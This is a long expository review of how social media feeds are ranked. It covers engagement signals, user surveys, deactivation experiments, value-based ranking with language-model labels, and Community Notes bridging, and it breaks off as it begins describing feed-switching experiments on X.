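A defender of engagement ranking could argue that people see angry posts because they like them. A similar explanation was right about YouTube. Many people blamed its recommender for leading viewers to extreme channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through links on other sites or had subscribed to the channels, as Milli and her co-authors recount.

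The Twitter audit compared the ranked posts with posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The comparison isn't perfect, because people often follow accounts that the ranker first showed them. Someone could also follow a politician and want to see only his angriest posts, with no way to ask for them, so the team also asked people about each post. If the ranker had been showing people the political posts they would have picked themselves, those posts should have scored higher than the chronological ones, but they scored lower. The case for the ranker is stronger when posts of all kinds are counted together, since people slightly preferred its selection.

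Some people probably gave answers that made them look good, but the third feed suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the result. People who wanted to appear high-minded would presumably have rejected posts attacking their opponents, yet those posts stayed about as common. The defender is largely right on this point, since people seem to deliberately choose political posts they agree with. Other evidence, such as the lower willingness to pay in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, doesn't depend on what people say about individual posts.

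A better defence of the angry reply is that the woman on X may believe the politician is dangerous and that somebody ought to answer him. She would then be replying because the post offends her values, and might be glad afterwards that she did. Epstein and colleagues recorded which posts people replied to, but not whether they regretted replying, so their data can't distinguish this from a loss of temper. Even so, feeling a duty to answer one such post doesn't mean she wants to see ten more the next morning, and a formula that ranks posts higher when she is likely to reply will tend to show them to her.

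## Measuring satisfaction and wellbeing

X could have asked the woman whether she was glad she had answered the politician, how her last week on the site had gone, or how she had been feeling in general. Such questions get closer to what matters than a count of replies does, but fewer people answer them and the answers change more slowly. The available measures can be roughly ordered by this tradeoff.

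| Measure | What it captures | Who supplies it | How soon it moves | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as replies and viewing time | What held a user's attention or provoked her | Nearly everyone, though a minority supply most of it | Hours or days | Authors write posts that provoke replies |
| Explicit feedback, such as "see less often" | A deliberate wish about future posts | A few percent of users | Days | Groups report their opponents' posts |
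| Survey answer about a post | Her opinion of that post | The few who get the question and answer it | Days | The company picks a convenient wording |
| Survey answer about recent experience | What she remembers of a visit or a week | The few who get the question and answer it | Weeks | The company adds controls that do nothing but please people |
| Wellbeing over weeks | Her mood or satisfaction with life | People who take part in studies | Weeks or months, if at all | Participants give the answers they think researchers want |

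Much of what outsiders know about the middle of this ladder comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues held a day-long workshop for 18 people, including staff of seven major platforms, then looked for public evidence on each point. Much of that evidence came from leaked Facebook documents.

### Buttons and questions

Only a few percent of users use the controls that affect their ranking, other than following accounts. Some don't know the controls exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a survey of 274 people, weighted to match adult American YouTube users. About 94% knew of the "Dislike" button, but almost 44% didn't know about another of the site's feedback controls.

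Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts in their feed when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% kept them hidden when Meta turned it on for them.

The people who do press such buttons may have their own reasons. Some Twitter users reported posts to help a cause they supported, and some platforms now cap the influence of such signals. But rare feedback can still be useful. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones in 2022. The company trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to predict which posts people would dislike. When it added these predictions to the ranking, survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

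A company can choose whom to survey, so it can include people who never press any buttons and ask about posts they scrolled past. But the wording matters a great deal. Workshop participants said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale with four favourable options out of five, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", presumably to separate the videos people loved from those they didn't mind.

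Companies can also exploit the wording of questions. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that staff can try different questions until they find an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way may be sensible, but the answers are then weak evidence that users wanted the change they are used to justify.

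Asking users about recent experiences can reveal problems that aren't tied to any one post. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Recipients notice harassment that depends on who sent a message, which a classifier may miss. In 2023 YouTube asked visitors what had been wrong with their homepage that day, with options such as too many clickbait videos. General satisfaction is a less reliable guide. The CHAI synthesis cites evidence that placebo controls, which change nothing, can make users more satisfied.

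Companies seldom publish such surveys. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California independently collects similar reports for its index of user experience. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the center has replicated many of the companies' results, including those on negative experiences with political content. An outside index lets anyone compare platforms without the companies' permission, but it can't isolate the effects of ranking. People on one site may report more bullying only because its users are different.

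### Predicting the answers that people didn't give

Users answer surveys about only a small share of the posts in their feeds, so companies train a model on those answers to predict the rest. YouTube does this with its satisfaction surveys and says its model predicts how everyone would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose examples include smaller sites such as Dailymotion, found the practice "far from pervasive".

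Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank short videos. Facebook asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It converts their answers, given on a scale from 1 to 5, to yes or no. It then trains a small model to predict a yes from the main ranker's existing predictions and other information about the user and the video, and adds the new prediction to the ranking formula.

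Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), give a formula for the last step. They work at Meta too, but asked a different question: how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like this one. If p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, then:

new score = old score + α, if p is above 0.76

new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

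The score stays the same when p is between the two thresholds. The team chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would get a favourable answer. Meta doesn't publish α and β, but suppose they are 0.05 and 0.5, and three videos each have an old score of 0.50. The score of the video with p = 0.80 rises to 0.55, the one with p = 0.50 stays at 0.50, and the one with p = 0.18 falls to 0.40.

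Meta reports that when its earlier rules classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model, trained to predict answers to Meta's survey question about interests, raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the model was evaluated partly on the same question it was trained on. Still, they suggest that a platform can sometimes please users more by this measure without losing engagement.

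The predictions are fairly crude. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Meta's model works largely from predicted likes, shares and viewing time, so much of what it learns is how to combine these better. If none of its inputs distinguishes an angry reply from a friendly one, it can't learn the difference from survey answers.

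### Who answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality, because they directly reflect users' true satisfaction. This overstates their quality if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

Suppose a platform asks 100,000 viewers whether they liked a certain kind of video. Half are frequent users, and 60% of them liked it. The other half are occasional users, and 20% of them liked it, so 40% of all the viewers did. If 3% of the frequent users and 0.5% of the occasional users reply, the platform gets 1,750 answers, of which 950, or 54%, are favourable. If it asked ten times as many people and the reply rates stayed the same, it would get ten times as many answers, but 54% would still be favourable.

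The usual remedy is to give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. *USM* (2024), which describes surveys in a working recommender, divides each answer by the person's predicted chance of responding. In the example, a frequent user's answer counts 33.3 times and an occasional user's 200 times. This weighting gives the correct total of 40,000 favourable answers out of 100,000.

But weighting works only if the platform can use what it knows about people to predict who will respond. Suppose that, within each group, people who liked the video are twice as likely to respond as those who didn't, while each group's overall response rate stays the same. The raw figure becomes 69%, and weighting brings it down only to 54%. The platform couldn't detect the remaining error from its records, because it doesn't know what the people who didn't respond thought.

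A ranker trained on such answers would show this kind of video too often, especially to occasional users, most of whom don't like it. Meta weights its survey answers in a similar way but still lists sampling and delivery bias as a problem to work on.

### Inferring value from one trusted button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, looked for a way to judge value without a survey. They treated whether a user values a recommendation as a hidden yes-or-no fact. They then chose one behaviour, the anchor, and assumed what it meant. On Twitter the anchor was pressing "See less often", which they assumed users never do on something they value.

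If that is right, every press comes from someone who didn't value the item. For any other behaviour, such as replying:

probability that she didn't value it, given that she replied = (share of replied-to items that get a press) ÷ (share of unvalued replied-to items that get a press)

Suppose people value half of the notifications they open, and press the button on 1% of all the notifications they open. If they never press it on notifications they value, they press it on 2% of the ones they don't. Suppose also that people who don't value a notification are equally likely to press the button whether or not they replied. If people press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, the chance that they didn't value one of these is 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%, so the chance that they did is 90%. Repeating this calculation for every behaviour and combination of behaviours gives a complete scoring rule,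 and nobody has to decide how much a reply is worth.

The method rests on three formal assumptions about the anchor. First, it must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. Second, it must not cause the user's other behaviours, which is plausible for a button that people press last. Third, once a user has pressed it, the earlier steps, such as opening the notification, must not change what the press indicates about value.

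Milli and her co-authors applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. In their first full attempt, most behaviours looked like signs of low value, and a click implied only a 32% chance of value. People often open a notification to find out what it is before they press "See less often", so opened notifications get more presses. After the team allowed for this, a click implied a 65% chance of value, watching a video 77%, and replying 93%. The model also captured patterns that a weighted sum of separate actions would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had arrived through the notification, but not if they were already in the app.

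The estimates also depend on the designers' assumptions. They assumed that users valued half of all notifications. They also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random, and used these to estimate how people treat things they don't value. Some people must have valued a few of the random notifications, and the team warned that this part of the method gives only a rough estimate.

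The figure for replies is also a reason for caution. If someone writes an angry reply and doesn't press the button, like the woman on X, this method treats that as evidence that replies signal value. When few people use the button, the habits of those who never press it can also look like signs of value. Milli and colleagues mainly checked whether the estimates looked sensible, and suggested comparing them with survey answers and with what happens when a platform uses them for ranking.

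### Retention, quality and satisfaction

Platform staff at the workshop thought that adding quality scores to an engagement-ranked feed would bring even more people back. These scores rate a post regardless of who is viewing it, and might come from paid raters or from a classifier that detects spam or clickbait.

Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which in both cases would have shown the opposite of the long-term effect.

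The case for surveys was less clear. Several platforms said that at least one of their predicted survey answers was associated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and his co-authors knew of no clear public evidence. Meta's staff have since published some in *Retentive Relevance*, which tested how well a model could predict whether a user would return to the platform's videos the next day. A model that used the user's behaviour was right 78% of the time. Adding the user's answer about how likely they were to return raised this to 83%. Adding either their answer to "Was this video worth your time?" or their rating of how well the video matched their interests made no difference.

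Bakhshi and colleagues see this as a success for the question about returning. In a 14-day test, ranking by it reduced "not interested" feedback by about 2.6% and raised visits per user by about 0.03%. But a person can expect to come back for something she considers a waste of time, as the two-selves model described earlier would predict. A company that picks its survey questions by how well they predict retention may therefore drop the one closest to satisfaction. The evidence for that is limited, since each answer concerned a single video and the outcome covered only a single day. Meta also reports that ranking by the question about interests improved retention.

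Measures of satisfaction and wellbeing barely change when a company changes its ranking. After Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% in one test. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization typically shift by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

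An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, if it doesn't use their earlier answers. For a shift of 0.02, it needs about 39,000 in each. Few researchers outside the companies can recruit that many people, and a company that changes its ranking every few weeks can't wait months for each result. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can reduce the unwanted contact teenagers get from strangers, but making teenagers happier in general is difficult.

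### Paying people to leave

Researchers can produce a larger change by taking away the whole platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the academics, whom Meta didn't pay, had the final say over the analysis and text.

In autumn 2020, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the American presidential election. They offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away. Before and after the experiment, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four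 weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically strong, but the Instagram result is no longer significant after correcting for the many other outcomes the team tested. An effect of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%.

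The team found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, with a weighted average of 0.11. The highest estimate came from a study of 140 people, and none of the studies had more than 1,955. Small studies give erratic results, and those with striking results may be more likely to be published, so the 2025 estimates are probably closer to the truth for a break of this kind.

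Experiments that pay people to leave social media have their own limits. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and those who did were willing to give up their accounts for $25 a week, so the people who depend on the platform most are probably missing. Participants also knew what the experiment was about, and some may have said they felt better because they expected to. Finally, their friends stayed on the platform, and someone who leaves alone may miss things that she wouldn't miss if everyone left together.

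The effects also differed between groups. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 among women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much in every other group. The effect of leaving Facebook was concentrated among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results need to be replicated, but the Instagram result is consistent with the common worry about its effect on young women.

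### Why the averages don't settle the case against ranking

People who deactivate Facebook lose their friends' news, their groups and the advertisements along with the ranking, so the 0.060 effect does not isolate the harm done by Facebook's ranker. It therefore cannot show that this harm is trivial, and multiplying it by billions of users would not give the ranker's total harm.

Suppose friends' news improves a user's mood by 0.10 standard deviations and the ranking worsens it by 0.16. Leaving would then improve her mood by 0.06. Making the ranking a little over a third less harmful would improve it by the same amount, and she would still get her friends' news. Suppose instead that friends' news worsens her mood by 0.06, because she compares her life with theirs, and the ranking makes no difference. Leaving would again improve her mood by 0.06, but no change to the ranking would help. The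 experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Even if leaving had no effect, a harmful ranking could be cancelling out the pleasure of keeping in touch.

The comparison also depends on what people do with the time they save. Phone records from part of the sample show that people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps, some of it on TikTok, YouTube and others with their own rankers. If all these rankers were equally harmful, switching from one to another might not change anyone's mood.

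Facebook's early history suggests that ranking does not cause all of social media's harm to wellbeing. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of the site's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook arrived. At that time, Facebook had no news feed to rank.

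## Ranking posts by stated values

X could give the woman more calm news without asking her about every post if it labeled which posts were calm. Such a label describes the post itself, whereas a predicted reply or survey answer describes her reaction to it. Companies have long used such labels to tackle particular problems. More recently, researchers have had language models label posts for many values at once and have let users decide how much each value counts.

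### One category at a time

Stray and colleagues use the term "values engineering" for the older practice of naming a problem, detecting it and adjusting the ranking. Classifiers trained on people's labels worked better against clickbait than simple measures such as the ratio of clicks to shares, probably because they drew on more human judgement and could capture subtler patterns. Designers can also use the method to promote qualities they want more of. Spotify, for example, called a playlist "fair" if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity.

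Each category needs its own definition, data and classifier, which take months if not years to develop. A clickbait classifier can't detect harassment, and even a harassment classifier can't determine how much harassment a company should tolerate for the sake of open debate. Classifiers can also be biased. Stray and his co-authors cite evidence that models of toxic language misclassify some remarks in ways that depend on race and gender.

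Language models make it much quicker to rank posts by stated values, because a written definition can replace thousands of labelled examples. In the method Bernstein and colleagues describe, designers choose something social scientists already know how to measure, turn its questionnaire or coding manual into a prompt, check the model's ratings against people's, and add the ratings to the ranking formula.

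Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, tried this with anti-democratic attitudes. They took eight attitudes from political science, including dislike of the opposing party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. They rated each post from 1 to 3 on how strongly it would promote each attitude, then added the ratings to get a total between 8 and 24. They call a ranking goal built from such a measure a "societal objective function".

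A post's score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. A sample prompt from Bernstein and colleagues has the model check a post for support for partisan violence, for name-calling, and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with none of these gets a 1, one with name-calling or exaggeration but no support for violence gets a 2, and one with all three gets a 3. These rules don't cover a calm post that endorses violence, and they give a 2 to a post that exaggerates about a tax bill.

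The first experiment used ratings that two researchers made by hand. In March 2023, it randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to different versions of a mock feed or to no feed. Each feed contained 60 real political posts from Facebook. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, moving the high-scoring posts to the bottom reduced dislike of the opposing party by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them with pro-democratic posts reduced it by 0.20. A reduction of 0.25 would move someone from the 50th percentile of dislike to about the 40th. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.75 with the researchers', and a feed ranked by GPT-4 also reduced dislike by 0.25 standard deviations in a new group of 558 people.

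Jia and colleagues found no loss of engagement or satisfaction. But people spent only about seven minutes on a feed of only political posts, and answered the questions straight afterwards. The researchers also chose the goal, which covered only political posts.

### Nineteen values and a weighted sum

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and their co-authors, instead starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which is meant to cover the whole range of human values. Schwartz identified 19 basic values and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for everyone, reflect similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. A designer who uses the circle can see what a feed loses when it promotes one value.

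The method has three steps. First, GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers rated by hand. It gives the post a value label from 0 to 6 for each of the 19 values. Second, the user gets a weight from −1 to 1 for each value, either from a questionnaire about her values or from sliders that she sets herself. Third, the program calculates a score for each post and sorts the feed from highest to lowest:

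score = Σ (user's weight for a value × post's label for that value)

Suppose a user gives Caring a weight of 1, Achievement 0.5 and Dominance −1, and leaves the rest at 0.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Dominance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse thanks the colleagues who helped her qualify | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 + 1 − 0 = 5 |
| A founder boasts of crushing his rivals | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 |
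| A photo of a sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurse's post comes first. The boast and the sandwich tie, and the program leaves tied posts in the order X's ranker gave them.

This sum has the same form as X's own formula, but it adds up what a post expresses instead of what the user is likely to do. The user controls the weights, but not which posts are available. The researchers reordered only the posts that X had already picked for each person's "For You" feed, so their ranking couldn't add a calm report that X had left out.

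The labels also don't distinguish between posts that contradict a value and posts that simply don't express it. GPT-4o gives both a 0, so a post mocking charity gets the same score for Caring as a post about a sandwich. If a user asks for more caring posts, she will see them higher up, but her request won't move the post mocking charity below the one about the sandwich.

Adding up the labels can favor posts that faintly express many values over posts that strongly express one. If a user gives ten values a weight of 1, a post that faintly expresses all ten scores 10, while one that strongly expresses only Caring scores 6. A weighted sum also can't represent a preference that depends on context, such as wanting to see caring in political posts but not elsewhere. Jahanbakhsh's team accept these limits because people can understand a linear formula and companies already use such formulas. A more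 complex formula could represent more preferences, but would make it harder to explain to a user why a post appeared.

### Can people see the difference?

In the first study, 141 American X users filled in a 57-question survey about their values. Each then compared four pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own "For You" posts. One feed in each pair showed the top twenty posts ranked by a single value the person held strongly, and the other showed the top twenty in X's order. Participants picked the feed ranked by the value in 76.1% of trials. Random guessing would give 50%, so if people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the value in about 52% of trials.

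Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants picked the right feed in 89.7% of trials for Caring but only 62.0% for the freedom to determine one's own actions. This might be a problem for the woman on X. Of the 19 values, the closest to calm reporting is perhaps the one about not upsetting or harming other people, and participants picked the right feed for it in 47.1% of trials, no better than chance. That figure comes from only 17 trials, so the true rate could be much higher.

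In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves using sliders. Some could move only one slider, and others could move up to two, three, four, five or all nineteen. Participants recognised their own feed in 63.4% of trials overall, in 72.6% when they had moved one slider, and in 61.5% when they had moved more.

The evidence that a mixture of values is harder to recognise than a single value is fairly weak, though the idea is plausible. The main analysis found no significant decline in recognition as people moved more sliders. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and people chose how many sliders to move, up to a limit, so those who moved only one may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, nineteen sliders may give people less control than they appear to, since many users couldn't pick out the feed they had designed.

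Recognising a value-ranked feed also doesn't mean being better off with it. The researchers asked people which feed reflected the value or the chosen settings, and paid a bonus to those who got all four pairs right. They did not measure whether people would rather read that feed, or how they felt after using it for a month. Someone who strongly values caring may still find twenty caring posts in a row tedious.

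Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the weights they chose correlated with their survey answers at 0.39 on average. People tended to ask for more of what they valued, but their values didn't fully determine what they wanted to read. For example, an ambitious person may not want to read about other people's promotions.

The order of posts in the feeds these 47 people designed had almost no correlation (0.06) with X's order. The researchers take this to mean that current rankers don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little far, because the comparison covers only posts that X had already selected. X's ranker could have chosen suitable posts but ordered them differently. Pleasure and novelty were the most strongly expressed values in X's feeds, and values with a personal focus were on average more than twice as strong as those with a social focus. This could partly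 reflect what people write rather than what X selects, since the researchers didn't compare these posts with the ones X left out.

### Who decides what a post expresses

The ranking depends on GPT-4o's labels, so the researchers checked them against human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, while an individual rater differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model was at least as good as an individual rater for every value except stimulation, pleasure and achievement.

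This test is rather easy to pass when people disagree. Suppose four people rate a post for humility, and three give it a 0 and the fourth a 6. Each of the three differs by 2 from the average of the others, and the fourth differs by 6, so the raters' average error is 3. The average of all four ratings is 1.5, so a model that gave every post a 0, whatever its content, would have an error of 1.5, half that of the raters.

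In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test on a closely related set of ratings. They asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X and compared how each person ordered the 19 values within a post. Two people's orderings had an average correlation of only 0.201, even after training with worked examples. The correlation between a person and GPT-4o was lower, at 0.165. GPT-4o's prompt contained no examples, so this result doesn't apply exactly to the ranking method above. The absolute figures understate how much people agree, because most labels are 0 and one small change can reorder many values, but the comparison between the model and people is fair.

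Some of the disagreement came from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether she saw it in a post. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to see humility and several other values in posts. Averaging the ratings hides these differences, so a slider marked "Humility" will work as some users expect but confuse others.

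People still disagree when the task is clearer. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people rated 1,000 Russian texts, two people per text, by choosing each text's main value from a list of ten. The two people chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. Two language models had jointly chosen a label for each text. At least one of the two people agreed with that label for 95% of the texts, but both agreed with it for only 61.1%. The models' label was usually defensible, but often another label was too.

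Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 600 posts that people had rated fairly consistently, which raised the correlation between its labels and individuals' ratings to 0.294. They then asked each person 25 questions about posts that tend to divide raters and used the answers to adjust the labels for that person. This raised the correlation to 0.334, higher than the 0.260 correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The adjustment helped men and Republicans most, which suggests that the unadjusted labels had suited them less well.

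Labels based on each user's own judgement seem right for a feed meant to serve that user's wishes. They make less sense for a public goal such as reducing support for political violence, since the feed of a user who sees no violence in a threat would treat the threat as harmless. Language models may also favour Western ideas of a value, though this is hard to measure when people disagree about the correct label.

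### A library of values

Nineteen values may be too few, or the wrong ones. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered users 78. They collected 145 values from six lists, three from general psychology and social science and three from research on social media or recommenders. They then removed those that a model couldn't find in any post and merged those that usually occurred together. Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from the user's X feed and has GPT-4o-mini label each one 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. It then ranks the posts with the same kind of weighted sum.

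They removed values that a single post cannot have. "Diversity of content" describes a feed, and "control over your recommender" describes a platform. Any method that scores posts one at a time cannot account for such values. If a user asks for wisdom, the program can give her twenty wise posts that all make the same point.

In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library of values to the single list they had tried first. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full library tended to use broad values less. The average weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people who had only the list it came from and 0.07 among people with the full library, who may have used more specific values such as compassion instead. People commonly asked for more cheerful, useful and imaginative posts and less spam. Some people with a single list wanted values that even the full library lacks,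 such as the accumulation of wealth.

Kolluri and colleagues conclude that a large library of values lets people say more precisely what they want. This is plausible, but participants used the library for only ten minutes, and the values they saw first may have influenced their choices. Schwartz's circle shows which values conflict, whereas Alexandria offers more familiar choices, such as humour, but doesn't warn users when two of them conflict.

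### Asking in plain language

Sliders require people to express what they want using somebody else's list of values. Platforms have begun to let people type what they want instead. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a page that shows American users the topics it infers they like in its short videos and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. In February 2026, Threads, which Meta also owns, introduced "Dear Algo". Users write a public post that begins with those words and says what they want to see, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days.

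Bluesky, a smaller network, goes further by letting users subscribe to rankers that other people have built. Independent tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people design their own.

A typed request can express exceptions and conditions that a slider can't. The woman could ask for political news without insults. But the platform still has to turn her words into scores, and neither she nor anyone outside the company can easily check how it does this. The Instagram page is also organised by topic, so asking for less politics would remove the calm reports along with the angry posts.

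There is little public evidence on how many people use these newer controls or whether the controls make them more satisfied. Most older controls are used by only a few percent of users, which suggests that use of the newer ones will also be low. People also give up on controls whose effects don't seem to last. One of Alexandria's interviewees said that after marking posts "Not Interested", you take one wrong turn and "wind back up in that same topic space". A request that expires after three days could have a similar problem, though it also keeps a passing mood from shaping someone's feed indefinitely.

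### Agreeable bubbles

Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble", in which people promote only values that fit their ideology. Values are related to politics, so a liberal who asks for more posts expressing concern for everyone may get more posts by liberals without asking for them. The Twitter audit by Milli's team already shows a sign of this, since ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the number of posts from the other political side.

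Whether this would be a loss depends on what the posts were like. X's ranker tends to promote posts that clash with users' values, but a user who mainly sees her opponents' most provocative posts may not understand those opponents any better, so losing the posts could leave her no worse informed. Losing her opponents' civil posts as well would be a greater loss, and she couldn't tell from a value slider that it had happened.

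Jahanbakhsh and her co-authors suggest limiting how far a user can move any value from its usual level in the population, so that nobody can silence an opposing value completely. This would keep some variety in every feed but also override some of the choices the sliders were meant to give people. They also suggest bridging, which means favouring content approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

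### Bridging and Community Notes

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X. Volunteers, and more recently AI programs, write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X wants to show notes that people with different views find helpful, which a simple average of the ratings can't identify. Its core model predicts each rating as follows:

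predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline that applies to all ratings, i_u is the rater's general generosity, and f_u and f_n are numbers representing the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of f_u and f_n raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note's intercept, i_n, measures approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. In the standard version, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 for X to show it as helpful.

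The model's only input is the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or the right. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, with a penalty on large numbers that is heavier for intercepts than for viewpoints. If a shared viewpoint can account for a note's popularity, the model will therefore tend to fit the ratings through the viewpoint numbers instead of giving the note a high intercept.

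Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1, all are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.30. All 80 rate note A helpful, and all 20 rate it unhelpful. Note B averages 0.75 in each group. A simple average would rank A first, with 0.80 to B's 0.75.

Leaving out the penalty, the model has to predict 1 for the first group and 0 for the second in the case of note A:

0.30 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0

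This gives note A a viewpoint of 0.50 and an intercept of 0.20. For note B, both predictions must be 0.75, so its viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.45. X would show note B but not note A. The size of the larger group doesn't help note A, because the model attributes that group's support to the note's viewpoint.

The intercept measures agreement across a divide, and people on both sides can agree on something false. A correct note may also fail because one side rejects it. The single viewpoint number captures only the strongest division among raters. If they differ mainly over party politics, a note that both parties accept can still pass even if it offends a religious minority.

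A feed ranker could use the same calculation with likes or ratings of posts instead of ratings of notes. It would need no list of values and no language model to read the posts. Users couldn't set the weights to shut out the other side, but they would lose the ability to say what they personally want. A bridging ranker would also need some way to avoid favoring bland posts. Notes concern a disputed post, but in a feed, a photo of a puppy may win more approval across the political divide than any report about the politician, however fair.

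## What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

A ranker that picks angrier posts than people would choose doesn't necessarily change what those people think or feel. To find out whether it does, researchers give some people a different feed and compare them with people who keep the usual one. In most of these experiments, they have looked for a change in affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

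### Who can change a feed

A platform can change its own ranking for people on their phones, where most social media use happens, and can choose from every post it holds. But it decides what outside researchers may test. The academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 American election could try only changes the company had approved, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

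Other researchers use a browser extension, a small program that participants add to Chrome or Edge. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the posts X sends, passes them to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order. This delays the feed by a second or more, so the researchers delay the control group's feed too. They don't need X's permission, and they can test rankers that no platform offers.

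But an extension works only on a computer, and it starts from posts the platform's ranker has already picked, unless the researchers collect others themselves. It also changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, so, like a platform's own A/B tests, it can't show how people who write posts would respond.

### Switching the ranker off and on

In 2020, academics and Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, others fewer reshared posts, and others fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chronological feed did lower engagement and substantially change how much political content people saw. So attitudes didn't stay the same merely because the feed had barely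 changed.

Gauthier and his co-authors doubted that this result meant ranking has no influence on politics, because everyone in the chronological group had already used the ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The team randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as off.

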